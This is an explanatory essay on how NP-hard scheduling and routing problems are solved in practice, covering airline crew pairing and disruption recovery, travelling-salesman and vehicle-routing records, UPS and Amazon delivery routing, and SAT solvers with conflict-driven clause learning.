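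The solver must then turn a fractional answer into a real schedule. It does this by branching on which flight follows which, a rule that Gopalakrishnan and Johnson trace to Ryan and Foster in 1981. Branching on single pairings would do little, since ruling out one of a hundred trillion leaves many near-copies. For two flights r and s, the solver adds up the fractions of all the pairings in which s comes directly after r. One branch then requires that connection, and the other forbids it. To save time, Anbil and colleagues find connections whose total is close to 1 and fix them, merging the two flights into one. They then generate more pairings and repeat until fewer than 100 flights remain, and solve that last problem exactly. Because they don't go back and explore every alternative, the schedule is very good but not fully proven to be the best.

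Even the relaxations were hard for the computers of the time to solve. In 1989 John Forrest of IBM introduced Sprint, a method for linear programs with few constraints and a huge number of columns. Sprint solves the program for a small subset of the columns and uses the resulting prices to check all the others. It then keeps the columns used in the solution, adds a batch of the most promising new ones, and repeats. Anbil and colleagues report how long Sprint took on subsets of a list of 5.5 million pairings for an American Airlines problem with 837 flights.

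| Pairings | Primal simplex (minutes) | Dual simplex (minutes) | Sprint (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 50,000 | 11.1 | 3.99 | 0.86 |
| 250,000 | 397.8 | 100.7 | 21.5 |
| 500,000 | not given | 258.6 | 54.5 |

On the largest subset, Sprint took almost ten times as many steps as the dual simplex method, but each step was so quick that it finished in about a fifth of the time. It stayed about five times as fast as the problem grew from 50,000 pairings to 500,000, so its time to solve the relaxations grew at about the same rate as dual simplex's. The larger gain came from not having to list the pairings at all.

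### From local improvement to proven optima

Airlines used computers for crew pairing long before they could solve it in this way. Early programs chose among a small set of pairings that planners already liked. In the early 1970s IBM sold nine major American airlines a program called TPACS, which began with a complete schedule and improved it piece by piece. American Airlines developed it into TRIP, the trip re-evaluation and improvement program. TRIP picks about five pairings from the current schedule, generates every legal pairing that their flights allow, and finds the best set that covers those flights. If the new set is cheaper, it replaces the old one. TRIP then repeats the process with another few pairings.

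TRIP always has a usable schedule, so the planner can stop it at any time. But if it changes only five pairings at a time, it cannot find an improvement that requires changing six together, and it can get stuck on a schedule that is not optimal. Gershkoff's *Optimizing flight crew schedules* (1989) still found that solving many small subproblems worked better than solving one large problem. He estimated that American saved $18 million a year compared with its earlier enumeration methods. Schedules for fleets of up to about 200 flights a day seemed to be optimal, and he expected further savings on larger fleets.

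*Recent Advances in Crew-Pairing Optimization at American Airlines* (1991) reported that TRIP, the airline's crew-pairing system, saved more than $20 million a year and that ten major airlines and a railway had bought it. The effort used about 6,000 hours of computer time in 1989 and 1990, according to an airline description quoted in a University of Washington course slide. American spent over $1.3 billion a year on more than 25,000 pilots and flight attendants, so TRIP was saving about 1.5% of crew costs. The savings estimate comes from the people who built the system, though the number of buyers suggests that other airlines found it credible.

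The next step was to optimise the whole fleet at once. *Airline Crew Pairing Optimization Framework for Large Networks with Multiple Crew Bases* (Aggarwal, Saxena and colleagues, 2020) describes a study that IBM and American Airlines published in 1992. The team listed about 5.5 million pairings in advance and solved the relaxation for a few thousand of them. It then used the resulting dual prices to pick about 5,000 good pairings from the full list, and repeated the process. This gave large savings over local improvement, but the solution could use only listed pairings, and the list left out most legal ones. By 1998, Anbil and colleagues were generating pairings as needed, and several airlines were using the IBM system to plan their monthly crew schedules.

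*Aircraft Routing and Crew Pairing* (Parmentier and Meunier, 2017) describes progress on the two central stages of scheduling at Air France. Deciding whether a workable aircraft routing exists is NP-complete, and the usual approach was column generation with specially written code. Parmentier and Meunier instead wrote a direct integer program, with a variable for each possible connection between two flights and a count of days since each plane's last night at a maintenance base, and solved it with the general solver CPLEX. On Air France's four fleets, with 669 to 957 flights a week, CPLEX found a workable routing in 16 to 62 seconds. In under four minutes, it found the smallest number of planes that could fly the timetable. With extra constraints from the crew schedule, one case took thirteen and a half minutes. Parmentier and Meunier were surprised that nobody seemed to have tried this before,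 and they suggest the reason is that general solvers had only recently become able to handle such models.

For crew pairing, where more than 70 rules apply, Parmentier and Meunier still needed column generation, and they added a step that makes the answer provably optimal. Suppose the airline in the three-flight problem could fly all three flights as one trip for 20. At the final prices those flights are worth 15, so the trip costs 5 more than they are worth, and any schedule that includes it must cost at least 15 + 5 = 20. The airline already has a schedule for 18, so it can discard the trip. Parmentier and Meunier apply the same test to every legal pairing. After finding a first whole-number schedule, they generate all the pairings that the test can't discard and solve the problem once more.

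| Fleet | Flights a week | Flights per pairing (approx.) | Time to solve crew pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A320 | 918 | 3.3 | 9 minutes |
| A319 | 957 | 4.0 | 11 minutes |
| A321 | 778 | 4.7 | 34 minutes |
| A318 | 669 | 5.1 | 1 hour 21 minutes |
| All four together | 3,398 | 4.9 | 104 hours |

The researchers solved every instance to optimality. They say in their introduction that this took a few minutes, but their measurements do not support that. Among the single fleets, solution time rose with the number of flights in a typical pairing, and the fleet with the fewest flights overall took longest. This fits the counts above, in which longer pairings matter more than additional flights.

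On these fleets, nearly all the running time went on finding pairings and re-solving linear programs. Choosing whole pairings, the step that makes set partitioning NP-hard, took no more than 1.25%. Almost no branching was needed because the best whole-number schedule cost at most 0.012% more than the relaxation, compared with a gap of 17% in the three-flight problem. No theorem guarantees that airline timetables will have such tight relaxations.

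Planning aircraft routes and crew schedules separately can miss a cheaper overall plan. A crew can make a very short connection only if it stays on the same plane, so choosing the routes first restricts the possible crew pairings. Parmentier and Meunier cite two earlier estimates of the savings from planning both together, 1.6% and 5%. They solved the crew problem first, then checked whether any aircraft routing could support its short connections. If none could, they added a constraint ruling out that combination and solved the crew problem again. The exact constraint would have needed thousands of rounds, so they used a stronger one that might exclude the true optimum. On the fleets they tested, the result was still within €10 of the lower bound on cost.

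Large networks are still a problem. Aggarwal and colleagues work with an American airline's network of more than 4,200 flights, 15 crew bases and over a billion legal pairings, and argue that exact column generation is of questionable use at that scale. Their system generates new pairings with rules of thumb based on knowledge of airline operations, so it can't guarantee an optimal solution.

### When the plan breaks

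Anbil and colleagues ended their 1998 paper by noting that attention was turning to schedule repair. After bad weather or a mechanical fault, planes are out of place and the airline needs answers in minutes rather than hours to get back on schedule. It can cancel flights as part of the solution. Crews are partway through their pairings, and their remaining legal hours depend on what they have already done that day. Planners can work from a timetable, but repair depends on where planes and crews are now.

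In December 2022, Southwest Airlines cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers (U.S. Department of Transportation, *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown*, 2023). Its chief operating officer, Watterson, gave the airline's account in his testimony to a Senate committee, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (2023). A winter storm forced Southwest to cancel nearly all its flights at Denver and Chicago Midway, its two largest stations, where a quarter of its flight crews were based. Most crews work three-day pairings, so a crew that could not leave Denver on the first day was missing from flights elsewhere on the second and third. The storm was worse than forecast, and the airline had to cancel many flights shortly before departure instead of in planned batches.

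Each late cancellation broke a pairing, and staff fell behind in recording the changes. Watterson testified that the crew software never stopped working, but that it could not reassign anyone without up-to-date crew schedules. Southwest's chief executive, Bob Jordan, said in an interview for Cranky Flier's *We Really Messed Up Here* that the software could find crews only for future flights and could not deal with problems already in the past. Southwest trained more than 100 employees from other departments to repair the records by hand so that the software could run. Fortune (2022) reported that on Christmas Day, with the weather improving and competitors recovering, hundreds of Southwest flights still had no crew assigned. The airline cut its flying by two-thirds for three days, moved crews and planes into position, and returned to a full schedule on 30 December.

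Southwest's breakdown combined three kinds of failure, and only one concerned optimisation. The first was a shortage of people to process schedule changes and, by the airline's own account, of winter equipment. A shortage of pilots was not the main problem. Murray (2023), the president of the pilots' union, told the same Senate committee that between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day were riding as passengers to reach other assignments, and that very few cancelled flights lacked a captain and first officer when the airline cancelled them. The second failure was in the data, where a backlog of unrecorded changes built up. The third, which Murray also describes, was in the optimisers. One program rearranged planes and passengers with little regard to crews, while another found solutions for pilots and flight attendants separately, and these could contradict the first program's plan. This is the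 same gap between aircraft routing and crew pairing, at a time when nobody had hours to close it.

The union was in a dispute with management, and management had reason to say that its technology had worked, but their accounts agree on the sequence of events. Murray noted that other airlines used the same crew software during the storm without trouble. In its final summary, Southwest Airlines (2023) named three root causes: too little winter equipment, waves of late cancellations that forced staff into slow manual work, and poor coordination between departments. None of these accounts describes a solver that had the right data and ran out of time. The episode is therefore weak evidence that schedule repair is computationally out of reach, and stronger evidence that a good optimiser is useless when its data are a day old.

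Delta Air Lines had a similar failure in July 2024 from a different cause. On 19 July, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled Windows computers around the world. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, according to its regulatory filing, reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024). More than half of Delta's systems ran on Windows, and staff had to repair each one by hand. Delta Air Lines' *Delta people working 24/7 to restore operation, support customers* describes the crews as fully staffed. The system that matches crews to flights was taking longest to recover, because it had to synchronise with everything else.

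By the fourth day American and United had restored their operations, while Delta cancelled about a fifth of its flights. Skift's *Delta's Meltdown Enters Day 4 After IT Outage* reports that Delta was having trouble locating its crews, and that according to its chief executive, Ed Bastian, the crew system could not process so many changes. He later put the cost at $500 million (Flying, *IT Outage Cost Delta Air Lines $500 Million*). Delta's staff were available, but it lacked a current record of where they were. The crew system made this worse because it could not process updates fast enough, but that is little evidence of how hard the underlying optimisation was.

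By July 2023 Southwest had fixed its most obvious gap by deploying an upgrade from GE, its crew software supplier, that could work through a backlog of broken crew schedules. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025), issued in December 2025, records that the airline had spent over $112.4 million on its control centre, including optimisers to put both aircraft and crews back on schedule. The department credited that spending against the last $11 million of Southwest's fine. It noted that, among the ten largest American carriers, the airline had risen from sixth for punctuality and eighth for completed flights in 2022 to third in both for the first nine months of 2025.

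The rankings are poor evidence that the new recovery tools work. Southwest was already second for punctuality in the first three months of 2023, before most of the investment could have taken effect, and a nine-month ranking mostly reflects ordinary days. The money also paid for better gate assignment and flight planning, which help with or without a storm. The order contains no figures on how quickly the new optimisers can rebuild a schedule after mass cancellations.

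## Delivery routing

An airline can run its solver for hours because it will use the crew schedule for a month. A parcel company gets a new list of addresses every day, and each van needs a route by the time its driver arrives. Complexity theory has two standard versions of this task. In the travelling salesman problem (TSP), one vehicle must visit every stop and return by the shortest route. In the vehicle routing problem, the company has several vehicles with limited capacity and must also decide which one serves each stop. Both problems are NP-hard, but mathematicians can solve far larger instances of the TSP. They have found provably shortest tours through more than 80,000 stops. For the vehicle routing problem, proving in 2025 that a delivery plan for 383 customers was the best possible took one and a half CPU-years (one processor running for a year and a half).

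### Leaving out most of the constraints

A linear program could find the shortest tour directly if it included every constraint that separates tours from other answers. Cook (2009), in *Fifty-Plus Years of Combinatorial Integer Programming*, recounts how the mathematician Harold Kuhn tried this in 1953. Kuhn found that five cities already need 390 constraints, and he gave up because the number grows so fast with more cities. But in a lecture that August, he pointed out that a solver may not need them all. If a linear program with only some of the constraints returns a tour, that tour must be the shortest, because the missing constraints only rule out answers that aren't tours.

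George Dantzig attended the lecture. The following year, *Solution of a Large-Scale Traveling-Salesman Problem* (Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson, 1954) gave the shortest road tour through 49 cities, one in each of the 48 states plus Washington, D.C. The three found it by hand in a few weeks.

The model has one variable for each pair of cities, which is 1 if the tour uses the link between them and 0 if it doesn't. Fractions are also allowed. At first, the only rule is that the variables for the links at each city add up to two, one to arrive by and one to leave by. Suppose there are six cities, with A, B and C in the east and D, E and F in the west. Cities on the same side are 1 apart, and any eastern city is 10 from any western one. The shortest solution that obeys the rule is two separate triangles, ABC and DEF, with a total length of 6.

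That is not a tour, because the salesman never gets from one triangle to the other. Any real tour has to leave the group {A, B, C} and come back, so the links between this group and the rest must add up to at least two. This is a subtour constraint. Every answer uses six links in total, so if c of them cross between east and west,

length = 10c + (6 − c) = 6 + 9c

With the new constraint, c is at least 2 and the length is at least 24. The tour A-B-C-D-E-F-A has length 24, so it is optimal.

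For larger instances, the solver repeats these steps until the answer satisfies every subtour constraint. If the answer is still fractional, the solver needs other kinds of cutting plane.

Dantzig and his colleagues could leave out seven of their cities, because the road between Washington and Boston passes through them. The remaining 42 cities have about two trillion possible subtour constraints. According to Cook, the final proof used 23, and 16 of those only stop the tour from counting a link more than once. It also used two constraints of another kind. They discarded many links with the same test that Parmentier and Meunier later applied to crew pairings. Kuhn was right about the number of constraints, but nearly all were irrelevant to this instance.

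### From 49 cities to 85,900

For two decades almost nobody improved on this, and in 1975 the record was still only 67 cities, according to the University of Waterloo's list of record tours. It then rose quickly, as researchers found new families of cutting planes and programmed computers to search for them. Most records since 1994 come from Concorde, a program by David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal and William Cook.

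| Year | Stops | What they were | Computer time (CPU-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 49 | American cities | by hand |
| 1977 | 120 | cities | not given |
| 1987 | 2,392 | points | not given |
| 1994 | 7,397 | points | not given |
| 2001 | 15,112 | German cities | 22.6 |
| 2004 | 24,978 | Swedish towns | 84.8 |
| 2006 | 85,900 | points on a computer chip | 136 |
| 2021 | 57,912 | Dutch monuments | 97 |
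| 2024 | 40,426 | Japanese convenience stores | 43 |
| 2025 | 81,998 | South Korean bars | 44 |

The computer times come from the University of Waterloo's pages on each computation, including *Solution of a 15,112-city TSP*, its page on the Swedish tour, *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900* and *korea81998 Computation*. The times are for different processors, so they are only roughly comparable.

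Between 1977 and 2006 the record doubled about every three years. At that pace it would now stand near eight million, and another page from the University of Waterloo once made a similar extrapolation. Nobody has reported a proof on that scale, probably partly because only a handful of people do this work, on servers that are otherwise idle. The trend was also a poor basis for a forecast, because each record was a single instance that its solvers had chosen.

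The 2025 computation shows how much the method still matters. The number of possible tours of the bars is about 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes. University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* quotes a claim in the Washington Post that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities, which is true only if it checks the routes one by one. For the Dutch tour in 2021, branch and bound examined 386,025 cases. For the Korean tour, Cook's team spent longer on cutting planes, compared 16 ways of splitting each case before choosing one, and needed only 2,121 cases. The team doesn't know how much of the reduction came from the new strategy and how much from luck with this instance, and it can't do enough runs to find out.

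Smaller instances are routinely solved. *Hard to Solve Instances of the Euclidean Traveling Salesman Problem* (2018) reports 100 runs of Concorde on each of 93 standard instances. Every instance with fewer than 1,000 cities took less than a minute. The slowest run overall, on an instance with 1,817 cities, took almost 16 hours. Hard cases still exist, and the same paper presents a family of instances constructed to be hard for Concorde.

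*Solving the Clustered Traveling Salesman Problem via TSP methods* (2020) cites a finding by Holger Hoos and Thomas Stützle that Concorde's median running time on n randomly placed cities is proportional to about 1.24^√n. This grows much more slowly than the 2ⁿ of the best worst-case guarantee, but going from 1,000 cities to 4,000 still multiplies the time by about 900.

The formula does not fit the record solutions well, though. Going from 15,112 points to 85,900 should multiply the time by nearly 10¹⁶, but the actual CPU time rose sixfold. Some of that difference comes from faster machines and better cutting planes. Much of it probably comes from the instance, since the points on a chip lie in regular patterns, unlike random cities. A forecaster using the random-instance formula in 2001 would have concluded that solving the 85,900-point instance was impossible.

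### Good tours long before proofs

A delivery company needs a short tour, but not a proof that it is the shortest. The standard way to find one is local search, which starts from any tour and keeps making small changes that shorten it. The simplest version, 2-opt, removes two links and reconnects the two pieces the other way round. If a tour crosses over itself, 2-opt removes the crossing. It stops when no such swap shortens the tour, which often leaves a tour that only a larger change would improve.

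Shen Lin and Brian Kernighan published a better method in 1973. It builds up an exchange one link at a time, without fixing the number of links in advance, and continues as long as the total saving is positive. Suppose the method removes a link of length 10 and adds one of length 6, for a saving of 4. It then removes a link of 7 and adds one of 9, which reduces the total saving to 2. Next it removes a link of 8 and closes the tour with a link of 5, which raises the total saving to 5. A method that required a gain at every step would have stopped after the first step.

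When these exchanges can no longer shorten the tour, the program makes a random change to it, called a "kick", and starts improving it again, keeping the new tour if it is shorter. *The Traveling Salesman and Related Stochastic Problems* describes this as chained local optimisation. The strongest program of this type is LKH, by the Danish computer scientist Keld Helsgaun.

LKH usually finds the best tour long before anyone can prove that it is the best. Helsgaun had a tour of the Korean bars an hour after receiving the data and a shorter one the next day. About three months later, the Waterloo team proved that the second tour was optimal. According to a University of Waterloo page, Helsgaun reached the optimal length for the 85,900-point instance in May 2004, almost two years before the proof was complete. The best tour from March 1996 was already within 0.08% of that length, so anyone who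 needed to drill that chip had a good enough tour ten years before the proof.

Gaps stay small on much larger instances. For a tour of about 1.9 million places around the world, the University of Waterloo reports that Helsgaun's best tour is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest, based on a bound from Concorde. Cook's team has also built a tour of 1.33 billion stars that is at most 0.38% longer than the shortest, according to the team's page, which a commenter quotes in *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*, a forum thread started by geeknews.

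### What several vehicles add

A company with more than one van must divide the stops among the vans before it can put each van's stops in order. In the capacitated vehicle routing problem, every customer has a demand, every vehicle has a limited capacity and starts and ends at the same depot, and the aim is to minimise the total distance. Many companies also have time windows, in which a driver may arrive early and wait but may not arrive late.

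Dividing customers among trucks makes the relaxation weaker. Suppose each truck carries 3 tonnes and three customers each want 2. Total demand is 6 tonnes, so a relaxation that only compares total demand with total capacity allows two trucks. But no truck can serve two of these customers, so a real plan needs three trucks.

The leading exact method, branch-cut-and-price, avoids this error by making each legal route a variable and using column generation, much as airlines do with crew pairings. In the example, the only legal routes serve one customer each, so the relaxation also needs three trucks. *RouteOpt*, by You and Yang, describes an open-source program of this type and the components that make it fast.

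As with crew pairings, finding a useful new route is itself a hard search. The program must track the load, the time and the customers already on the route. Tracking the customers takes the most computation, because n customers have 2ⁿ possible subsets. RouteOpt therefore records only some of the earlier visits, mainly those to customers near the current one. This allows some illegal routes that return to a customer after a long detour, which weakens the bound slightly but makes the search much faster.

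The program then tightens the relaxation with cutting planes. One kind rounds up the number of trucks. If a group of customers wants 7 tonnes and a truck carries 3, the group needs at least three trucks, so at least six links must join it to the rest of the map. Another kind, which includes the "at most one pair" rule from the three-flight problem, takes any three customers and requires that at most one route serve two or more of them. Cuts of this second kind are powerful, but the search for new routes has to check each one against the whole route instead of link by link, so every cut slows the search.

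Once the gap is small enough, the program can list all the routes that could still be part of an optimal solution and solve the problem once more using only those, as Parmentier and Meunier did with crew pairings. Before that final solve, a further test can delete up to 99% of the list. If the gap is too large to list the routes, the program has to branch.

The researchers You and Yang tested RouteOpt on standard instances with a one-hour limit. It solved all 22 instances with 60 to 99 customers, in 2.5 seconds on average, and 27 of the 30 with 100 to 199 customers. They gave the program the optimal cost in advance, so the times mainly measure how long it took to prove that cost optimal. After excluding easy instances, they tested it on 50 with 200 customers and time windows, and it solved 38.

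They then used a supercomputer on three larger instances that nobody had solved. These had 312, 358 and 383 customers and took 0.49, 0.36 and 1.5 CPU-years respectively.

| | Travelling salesman | Vehicle routing with capacities |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Under 1,000 cities, each in less than a minute | 60 to 99 customers, in a few seconds |
| Often solvable | 1,000 to 2,000 cities, in up to 16 hours | 100 to 199 customers, mostly within an hour |
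| Very large effort | 85,900 points, 136 CPU-years | 383 customers, 1.5 CPU-years |

The comparison is rough, because size alone doesn't determine difficulty. CVRPLib's *Updates*, the change log of the public library of vehicle routing instances, records proofs of optimality in January 2023 for three instances with 1,000 customers and time windows. Tight time windows can help an exact solver because they rule out many routes. But the library's main test set has been public since 2014, with 100 to 1,000 customers per instance, and 39 of its 100 instances still have no proof.

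This difference appears in the bounds, though not in the definition of NP-hardness. On the three instances that needed a supercomputer, You and Yang's relaxation was within 0.22% to 0.29% of the optimum before any branching, which would satisfy most companies. On Air France's crew schedules, the gap was at most 0.012%. With the wider gap, the instance with 312 customers needed about 710,000 cases. Its trucks made four or five stops each, the shortest routes of the three, and the instance with the longest routes needed the fewest cases, but three instances are too few to establish a rule.

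### Finding good plans for thousands of customers

Companies with more than a few hundred customers rely on heuristics. One of the best is hybrid genetic search, which keeps a population of plans and combines them to make new ones. It writes each plan as a single list of customers, without marking where each truck's route ends. To combine two plans, it copies a stretch of one list and adds the missing customers in the order they appear in the other. A quick exact calculation then finds the cheapest way to cut the new list into routes. Local search improves the result, and may pass through plans with overloaded trucks, although the program penalises them. When the population gets too large, the program removes plans that are poor or too similar to others, so that the search doesn't settle on one pattern too early.

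Queiroga, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *The XL Instances and the CVRPLib Best Known Solution Challenge*, compared this method with seven others. Hybrid genetic search was best on instances with 100 customers and on the smaller half of the main test set. AILS-II, which keeps improving a single plan, was best on larger instances. The researchers also ran every method 60 times, for two hours a run, on each of 100 new instances with 1,000 to 10,000 customers. AILS-II found the best plan for 93 of them. Its average run was 0.07% worse than the best plan any method found.

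That 0.07% is measured against the best known plan rather than a lower bound, so it is not an optimality gap. To test how good those plans were, Queiroga and colleagues opened a 30-day public competition in January 2026. Teams submitted 1,932 improvements and beat the starting plan on 99 of the 100 instances, in some cases with algorithms that language models had helped to design. On 95 of the instances, the final plan improved on the starting one by less than 0.2%, and the largest gain was 0.42%.

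The choice of software can matter more than that. On an instance with 1,653 customers and very long routes, the best solution from 60 runs of Google's free OR-Tools package was 9% longer than AILS-II's best. Queiroga and colleagues caution that they used default settings and that OR-Tools was not designed for instances of this size. Still, a company that runs a free package with its default settings may get routes much longer than necessary.

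### UPS and ORION

The parcel company UPS began modernising its pickup and delivery planning in 2003, which led to ORION (On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation). According to the publisher's summary of *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*, ORION gives each of the company's 55,000 American drivers a route every day. It plans for one driver at a time, with the packages already assigned, so each instance is small and close to a travelling salesman problem with time windows. One driver quoted in INFORMS's (2016) report on an operations research prize made between 110 and 118 stops a day.

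Computing the routes turned out to be the easy part. Fortune (2014) reported that ORION, a heuristic, compared about 200,000 possibilities for a route in around three seconds, though UPS's mathematicians had expected it to take 15 minutes.

Getting drivers to use the routes took much longer. Jack Levis, who led the project, recalled that UPS nearly cancelled it in 2007 because the program kept producing routes that nobody could carry out. The early versions minimised distance and ignored habits that customers relied on. A business that receives parcels every day doesn't want them at 10 a.m. on Monday and 5 p.m. on Tuesday, and frozen food can't wait until the van is nearby. UPS's chief scientist asked Bob Santilli, a senior project manager, to describe a perfect route. The finished system keeps each driver's route fairly consistent from day to day, even where a different order would be shorter.

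*UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) also describes problems with map data. An optimiser with the wrong travel time to a stop, or the wrong place to park, will plan a poor route however well it searches.

Pilot projects ran until 2009. ORION covered 10,000 routes by the end of 2013, and UPS expected to finish the roll-out by 2017, about fourteen years after the project began. Holland and colleagues estimated that the system would cost over $295 million to build and deploy, save $300 million to $400 million a year, and cut carbon dioxide emissions by 100,000 tons a year.

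In Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, Levis estimated that cutting one mile per driver per day was worth $50 million a year. To produce these savings, ORION would have to save the average driver the equivalent of six to eight miles a day, which is plausible for a full day's driving. But the figures come from UPS and its project team, and the published estimate is a forecast that also includes any gains from the rest of the overhaul, such as better data and closer supervision. UPS still told drivers to use their own judgement when a computed route looked wrong.

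### The routes that Amazon's drivers chose

Amazon later published evidence on how experienced drivers' routes differ from an optimiser's. In 2021 it ran a competition with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, using routes that Amazon drivers had driven in five American cities in 2018. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the 9,184 routes. Those in the larger of the two sets averaged 148 stops and about eight hours, of which 3.6 hours were driving. The organisers asked for programs that could predict the order in which a good driver would visit a new set of stops, rather than find the shortest route.

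Cook, Helsgaun and Stephan Held, a mathematician at the University of Bonn, won the $100,000 first prize as a team. The University of Waterloo's *JPT Optimization* reports that they began by finding the shortest tours for 1,107 of the routes that Amazon had rated highly. Concorde needed only 142 seconds on average to find and prove the optimum. A program based on LKH found the optimal tour for 1,058 of the routes in one second each on a laptop.

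The drivers' routes took 23 minutes longer on average than the optimiser's, or about 13%. Most of the difference comes from how Amazon packs the vans. Its warehouses divide each route's stops into about 20 zones, and the packages for a zone seem to travel in the same bag. Drivers nearly always finish one zone before they start the next. The team added this rule to the optimiser, then the order in which the driver visited the zones, and measured how closely its tours matched the drivers' routes.

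| Tour | Average driving time (seconds) | Score (0 is a perfect match) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible | 10,853 | 0.0703 |
| Shortest that finishes each zone before the next | 11,235 | 0.0487 |
| The same, with zones in the driver's order | 11,725 | 0.0051 |
| Driver's own | 12,250 | 0 |

About a quarter of the extra time comes from finishing each zone before starting the next, and about a third comes from the order of the zones. The rest comes from choices within zones, which hardly affect the score.

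The drivers may have been right to take the longer routes. The shortest tour is an exact solution, but it minimises only the driving time between stops, which is what Amazon's data count. Drivers spend more than half of the working day at the stops, looking for parcels and carrying them to doors. The extra 23 minutes of driving come to about ten seconds per stop, so a driver who finds each parcel ten seconds sooner by emptying one bag at a time loses no time overall.

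In the competition itself, the team didn't know the drivers' zone orders and had to predict them. Its program looked for a past route through similar zones, derived rules from it such as "visit this zone before that one", and gave them to the local search as constraints that could be broken for a penalty. This lowered the score to 0.033. Adding rules based on patterns in the zone labels lowered it to 0.020.

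Amazon's contest had 2,285 participants, according to the University of Waterloo's *Just Passing Through*. Amazon had asked for machine learning and other unconventional methods, but the top three teams all relied mainly on conventional optimisation. One reason is that 6,112 training routes are few for a learning system, and individual houses seldom appeared in more than one route. Cook expected that with much larger collections of routes, learning methods could find patterns in drivers' behaviour, which an optimiser could then use as constraints.

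## Logical satisfiability: solvers that worked before the theory changed

A parcel company wants the shortest route it can get, but other users only need to know whether a valid answer exists. An engineer, for example, may need to know whether any input can make a new chip give a wrong result. The general form of such questions is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether a given logical formula can be made true. SAT was the first problem proved NP-complete, but since about 2001 solvers have handled industrial formulas with tens of thousands of variables. In October 2026, AI systems refuted the leading conjecture about how long SAT must take. This removed the basis of hundreds of theoretical results but made no industrial formula easier to solve.

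### Clauses and settings

In a SAT formula, each variable is true or false. Solvers take the formula as a list of clauses, each of which joins variables or their negations with "or". A setting of the variables satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true. 3-SAT, the special case in which no clause has more than three members, is still NP-complete.

Suppose that a package manager, the software that installs other software, has to choose among five programs, A to E. Each program has a variable that is true if the manager installs it. Six rules become six clauses:

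| Rule | Clause |
|---|---|
| A and C together require D | not A, or not C, or D |
| A and C together require E | not A, or not C, or E |
| D and E clash | not D, or not E |
| The user needs C or D | C, or D |
| The user needs C or E | C, or E |
| The user needs A or B | A, or B |

Five variables have only 32 possible settings, so a computer can try them all. With n variables there are 2ⁿ settings, and theorists measure other methods against this exhaustive search.

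### Conflict-driven clause learning

Most complete solvers of the early 1990s worked by backtracking. They guessed a value for a variable, worked out everything that the guess forced, and guessed again. The second step, unit propagation, applies the rule that when all but one member of a clause are false, the remaining one must be true. When a solver reached a contradiction, it went back to its latest guess and tried the opposite value.

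Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) adds a step. After each contradiction, the solver works out which guesses caused it and records the cause as a new clause. On the package manager's rules, a run could go like this:

| Stage | What the solver does |
|---|---|
| Guess | A true, then B true, then C true |
| Propagate | A and C force D and E to be true |
| Contradiction | D and E clash |
| Learn | "not A, or not C" |
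| Jump back | Undoes C and B but keeps A; the new clause makes C false |
| Propagate | With C false, the user needs both D and E |
| Contradiction | D and E clash again |
| Learn | "C" |
| Jump back | Undoes A; C must be true, so A is false and B is true |
| Guess | D true, which makes E false, and every rule holds |

The package manager installs B, C and D.

The solver finds the first new clause by starting from the clash and replacing each forced variable with the variables that forced it. D and E clash. A and C forced E, so A, C and D clash. A and C also forced D, so A and C clash. B plays no part in the clash, so the solver can jump past it.

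A backtracking solver that made the same guesses would hit four contradictions, two with B true and the same two again with B false. If it had guessed ten irrelevant variables between A and C, it would hit 2,048 contradictions, while the CDCL solver would still hit two. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, a survey in *Communications of the ACM*, explains that the learned clauses amount to a logical proof in which the solver can use each clause repeatedly. A backtracking solver has to derive the same fact every time it needs it, which makes its proof exponentially longer for some formulas.

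Clause learning arrived in the late 1990s with a solver called GRASP, and in 2001 Chaff made it fast on large formulas. A clause can't force a variable's value while two of its members might still be true, so Chaff watches just two members of each clause and ignores the clause until one of them becomes false. When the solver jumps back to undo guesses, it doesn't have to change which members it watches. Chaff also tends to guess variables that appeared in recent contradictions, which keeps the search in one part of the formula. Later solvers delete learned clauses that look useless and regularly restart the search, keeping the other learned clauses.

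On formulas from hardware checking, the combination was up to a hundred times faster than any other approach. In the 2002 solver competition, only four of 19 entries used CDCL, and many entries crashed. Three years later, a short, open-source CDCL solver called MiniSat beat all the others, and its descendants were still competing in 2023.

### What people use SAT solvers for

Hardware and software checking supplied the formulas that drove this progress. In bounded model checking, an engineer tests whether a design can reach an error within its first k steps. The formula has one copy of the design's variables for each step, clauses that link each step to the next, and a clause requiring an error at some step. A setting of the variables that satisfies the formula shows how to trigger the error. If no such setting exists, the error cannot occur within k steps. For a design with 1,000 stored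 bits, checking 50 steps takes a formula with at least 50,000 variables. A later method, IC3, makes many small SAT calls and can prove that a design is safe for any number of steps.

Anyone can quickly check a satisfying setting, but a solver that reports "unsatisfiable" might have a bug. Modern solvers therefore write out a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. These proofs can be huge. Mathematicians used SAT solvers to show that nobody can split the whole numbers into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², and that proof is about 200 terabytes. Solvers also help with planning, computational biology and, as in the example above, working out which software packages are compatible.

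### Old solvers on new machines

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested how much of the progress came from better software. They ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 PC and a 2019 server. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas, drawn mostly from past competitions.

| Formulas solved, out of 200 | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
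|---|---|---|
| Old solvers (Grasp, zChaff, siege) | 73, 48, 37 | 76, 71, 93 |
| New solvers (Glucose, CaDiCaL, MapleSat) | 106, 98, 77 | 188, 190, 195 |
| At least one old solver | 87 | 124 |
| At least one new solver | 124 | 198 |

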